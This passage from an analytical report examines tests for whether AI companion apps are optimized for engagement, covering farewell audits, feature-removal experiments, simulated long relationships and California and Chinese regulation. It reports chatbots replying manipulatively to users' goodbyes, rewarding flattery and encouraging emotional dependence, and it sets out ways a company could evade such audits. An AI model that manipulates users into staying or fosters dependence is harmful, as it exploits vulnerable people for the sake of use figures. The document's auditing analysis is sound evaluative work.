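The method would be hard to apply to companion apps because attachment can bring people back long after a visit, whether or not they benefit. If Ana returns after two weeks because she feels guilty about neglecting her companion, the model would count her return as evidence of benefit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. Their proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but a companion that tells Ana it missed her violates that assumption. An app optimized for long-term engagement could therefore score very well on this measure.

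### Six candidate tests

Other tests look at how the chatbot behaves, what the company aims for, or what users think of the relationship. Some can be run with only an ordinary account, while others need the company's cooperation.

| Test | Access needed | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Say goodbye from a script | Ordinary accounts | Yes, on six apps |
| Signal that a user may leave | Matched accounts | Only in part |
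| Remove one feature at random | The company's cooperation | Yes on social media, to measure use |
| Track liking beside wanting | Volunteers surveyed for weeks | Yes, but to study a chatbot's warmth |
| Check whether use falls once a need is met | Volunteers with a definite goal | Proposal |
| Inspect training objectives and A/B measures | Internal documents | In part, through company papers and journalism |

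### How much a clinging goodbye reveals

In the farewell test by De Freitas and colleagues, five commercial companion apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes, while the wellness app Flourish did so to none of 200. Flourish's true rate could be slightly above zero, but a rate above about 1.5% would have less than a 5% chance of producing no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes.

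The likelihood ratio for a single manipulative reply is therefore at least 37.4/1.5, or about 25. Suppose Ana thinks her app is equally likely to behave like the five commercial apps or like Flourish. One manipulative reply would then raise the probability that it behaves like the commercial apps from 50% to at least 96%. By comparison, wanting a chatbot more while liking it less had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for relationship-seeking design.

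But the ratio of 25 is mostly evidence that Ana's app isn't Flourish. The 200 replies are strong evidence about one app but very weak evidence about other apps that don't optimize for engagement. If we count apps instead of replies, all five commercial apps gave manipulative replies and the one comparison app did not. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which gives estimated rates of 6/7 and 1/3. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 2.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to only 72%.

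Auditors could strengthen the test by comparing more apps. If they tested nine more apps whose developers demonstrably didn't optimize for engagement, and none gave manipulative replies, the same calculation would produce a ratio of about 10.

The calculation also assumes that all five commercial apps were optimized for engagement, which the audit did not establish. Chai, which is documented to optimize for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. Using that rate instead of the average would reduce the original ratio from 25 to 9.

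Auditors should send more than one goodbye before clearing an app. If an app replied manipulatively to 13.5% of goodbyes, as Chai did, its reply to a single goodbye would be acceptable 86.5% of the time, but 20 goodbyes would draw at least one manipulative reply in about 94% of audits. Even if every reply were acceptable, that would not rule out engagement optimization. The chatbot that Meta trained to earn hearts said goodbye more readily than before, and any company could train its chatbot to say goodbye politely while still optimizing the rest of its behavior for engagement.

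A developer could run a much better version of this test by sending the same goodbyes to a chatbot before and after training it for engagement. The app's purpose, characters and users would stay the same, so a rise in manipulative replies would almost certainly come from the training.

### Does the app notice that a user might leave?

Auditors could also create pairs of accounts with identical histories and have one account in each pair show signs of losing interest, such as shorter messages or missed days. If the app then sent that account more affection, gifts or notifications than its match, it would be responding to the risk of losing a user. Rauh and colleagues did part of this by leaving five apps unused and recording the notifications, but they had no matched accounts that stayed active.

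A good friend also pays more attention when someone withdraws, so a positive result could reflect concern for the user. To separate the two explanations, auditors could vary something that matters to the company but not to the user's welfare, such as the subscription renewal date. If Ana's companion became warmer three days before every renewal, even though nothing in her life or messages had changed, concern for her would be a poor explanation.

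This test would miss a company that tries equally hard to keep every user. It could also pick up ordinary marketing, such as a discount offered before renewal, so auditors would need to analyse the character's messages separately from the company's marketing.

### Taking one feature away

A company can learn what a feature does by removing it for a random group of users. Suppose it turned off daily rewards for half of its users. If they used the app less than the other half but were just as satisfied and got as much help from it, the rewards had probably been increasing use without benefiting users.

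An experiment's result can depend on how long it lasts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence discussed at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In one experiment, Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of randomly chosen users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

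YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it made "trashy" videos less prominent. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Yet platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing.

Use of a companion app might fall in the first month after its characters stop pleading with people to stay, then rise over the following year. An experiment that removes such a feature should therefore run for months and measure attachment and benefit as well as use. If removal lowers short-term use but raises long-term use, the company may have kept the feature only because it was optimizing for quick results.

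A company can also run the test by adding a reminder to take a break. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that such a reminder will have little effect on people who continue because they want to, but may considerably shorten sessions driven by impulse. In the earlier example, a reminder that stopped all impulsive messages would cut Ben's sessions from 10 messages to 5 in the version that is harder to put down, and leave them at 10 in the version with more to learn. OpenAI, which introduced break reminders in 2025, could test this by withholding them from some users at random.

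These experiments show what a feature does, but not why the company introduced it. They also depend on the company to run them and publish the results, and it has little reason to do either if the results would make it look bad.

### Liking, wanting and needs that end

If one user wants a chatbot more while liking it less, that tells us little about the chatbot's design, because the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The evidence that relationship-seeking chatbots produce this pattern more often is also fairly weak. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, and chance alone would produce one at least as large as theirs about 2.5% of the time. A test for a difference in either direction would have put that figure at about 5%, the usual cut-off for significance.

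Comparing large groups would work better than diagnosing individuals. If 25% of users showed the pattern with one version of a chatbot and 21% did with another, an experiment with about 1,700 users per version would detect the difference roughly 80% of the time. A popular app could easily recruit that many, though those users would have to answer the same questions every week. A difference would still need interpreting, because a chatbot's warmth can produce one even if the chatbot isn't optimized for engagement.

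Another test could recruit people with a need that will end, such as preparing for an exam, and measure whether they use the chatbot less afterward. One man in Chen and Hiniker's interviews no longer needed his AI companion after his exams. If Ben passes his Spanish test and his companion then starts giving him new reasons to return every day, the app may be optimized to retain him.

But Ben might keep using the chatbot because he enjoys the conversations or decides to learn Portuguese. Use also tends to fall over time in any app, so a decline after the exam wouldn't prove that the chatbot had made no effort to keep him. Researchers would need to randomly assign people with the same goal to different chatbots, measure separately whether they had reached it, and compare how much each group's use fell. The test would be much harder to run for loneliness or grief, which have no clear end date.

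### Reading the company's objectives

The most direct test is to find out what the company trains its chatbot to do and how it chooses between versions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can have an objective, and a company can pursue engagement at one level without stating it as a goal at another.

| Level | What the objective decides | What an auditor of a companion app might look for |
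|---|---|---|
| Topline | The goals of the company or a team | Targets for daily users or revenue |
| Holdback | Whether a team's new features worked over 6 to 12 months | Retention compared with users who never received them |
| Launch | Whether to release a feature after 1 or 2 weeks | Messages or return visits in A/B tests |
| Value function | What the system shows each user | The predicted chance that a reply keeps the user writing |

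A chief executive could truthfully say that the company's goal is users' well-being while its engineers release whichever version brings the most people back. An auditor who read only the company's mission statement would miss this. Chai's published objectives included conversation length at both the launch and value-function levels.

Even full access might not show whether an AI is optimizing for engagement. A signal labelled "satisfaction" could reward flattery, and thumbs-up ratings helped to do this in the GPT-4o update. Managers who see return rates on a dashboard may also favour versions that raise them, even if return rates aren't a written criterion.

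Cunningham and colleagues add that platforms themselves struggle to estimate which combination of signals maximises long-term retention. An auditor could therefore read every weight in a system without knowing how the system affected users. Inspecting the weights and also running an experiment that changes the objective would show both what the company was aiming for and how that aim affected users.

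### Simulating long relationships

Auditors don't have to wait months for real users if a language model can play the user. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four characters, including a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In some conversations, they told Sonnet to grow steadily more attached to the chatbot, until it treated the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in the character's life. They tested eight models in 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges each.

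Two language models then rated how much each reply encouraged the bond. In the first judge's ratings, six of the eight models encouraged it more when the user expressed attachment and dependence and treated the chatbot as human than they did in ordinary conversations. The exceptions were both Claude models. The first judge was the same Claude model that had played the users, but the second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order.

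The judges disagreed about how much the models differed. The highest-scoring model averaged 7.1 times the lowest model's score according to the first judge, and 2.4 times according to the second. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much worse one model is than another.

CoMPASS tests how a chatbot responds when a user seeks closeness, but it doesn't cover bonds that the chatbot initiates. A model trained to please human raters could score as badly as one trained to retain users, so a bad score wouldn't show that a model was optimized for engagement.

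Singh and colleagues point out that real attachments develop much more slowly than the ones they simulated. In a preliminary run of 36 exchanges, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved". Since researchers can change the number of exchanges, they could test whether chatbots concede more when users seek closeness gradually, which would at least show how the user's pace affects the chatbot.

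*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) simulated 432 relationships between users and chatbots over 30 days, with up to seven exchanges a day. The simulations covered six models, users from early childhood to age 29, and three degrees of psychological vulnerability. A language model updated each user's psychological state every day, and another scored the chatbot's safety.

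Shen and colleagues found that the estimated risk changed little after day 20, or 140 exchanges, and concluded from this that shorter tests can miss harm. Emotional dependence was one of the weakest areas overall but was usually visible early. Risks to the least vulnerable users tended to appear later, so a short test might detect the danger to someone like Ana but miss it for someone like Ben.

However, this conclusion is less secure because of how they measured decline. They tracked the share of relationships whose average safety score so far was at least as high as on the first day, which starts at 100% by definition. If scores fluctuated at random, that share would fall to roughly half, because about half of the relationships would have started on a better-than-average day. By day 30 it was between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model, so much of the apparent deterioration could be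 chance. They also judged whether the estimate had settled by comparing it with its value on day 30, which can't rule out changes in the third month.

The simulation can't show how fast people bond either, because the researchers partly set the speed themselves. They let each psychological variable, such as craving for attachment, change by at most 0.2 a day on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated user therefore needed at least five days to move from one end of the scale to the other, whatever the chatbot did.

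### What lawmakers have tried to test

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft of a bill on companion chatbots. The draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging more engagement, use or responses. The quoted wording closely matches the variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules from reinforcement research.

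A court might have struggled to apply this clause. Language models' replies naturally vary in quality, so almost any chatbot could be said to reward users unpredictably. An app that gave out virtual currency at the same time every day would have complied with the rule on unpredictable rewards, but it might have broken the rule on encouraging use. A language tutor that told Ben to practise more often might have broken that rule too.

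The clause was still in the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Legislators probably removed it on 4 September, the date of the only later amendment listed in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025). It does not appear in the law enacted in October, which AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces. The law also lacks the draft's requirement for regular third-party audits, which might have let outsiders check a company's objectives.

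The enacted law requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, as saying industry pressure had left the law "heavily watered down".

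SB 300, a follow-up bill, would not restore the clause on engagement. It would strengthen the rules on sexual content for known minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1 on 1 July 2026 and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee (LegiScan, *CA SB300*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed separate child-protection measures that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

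In December 2025, ahead of its 2026 rules, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that addressed dependence more directly. The draft barred companies from making addiction or dependence a design goal, required them to assess how dependent users had become, and prohibited them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Inspectors could check for obstruction by sending a chatbot scripted goodbyes.

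None of these provisions tests how quickly attachment grows. California's three-hour reminders and session limits concern how long someone uses a chatbot, and the Chinese draft addresses dependence whether it took a week or a year to develop.

### How companies could adjust to a rule about pace

Suppose a regulator investigated any app in which more than 20% of users became attached within a month. A company could try to stay below that threshold by instructing its characters not to express love until day 31, or by making users earn relationship levels more slowly. It could also advertise to fewer lonely people. In the earlier example of two identical apps, that would lower the share attached within a month from 28% to 16% without any change to the chatbot.

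The rule against fast attachment would also favour companies that optimize for engagement slowly. A company whose app hooked people in a week would have to redesign it, but one whose app deepened attachment over a year would not. If the first company copied the second, users might end up with bonds that were harder to break. A rule against slow attachment would instead reward companies for creating the bond sooner.

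Pace would then lose any value it had as evidence. Suppose that, before the rule, 60% of attached users in optimized apps had become attached quickly, compared with 30% in other apps, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the optimizing companies slowed attachment until their figure was also 30%, the ratio would fall to 1, even though they were still training their chatbots to increase use.

Companies could adjust to other tests too, but users would sometimes benefit. To pass a farewell test, a company has to stop its chatbot from pleading with people who want to leave, which helps those people even if the company still optimizes for engagement. A company might pass a pace test just by delaying the same pleas by a month.
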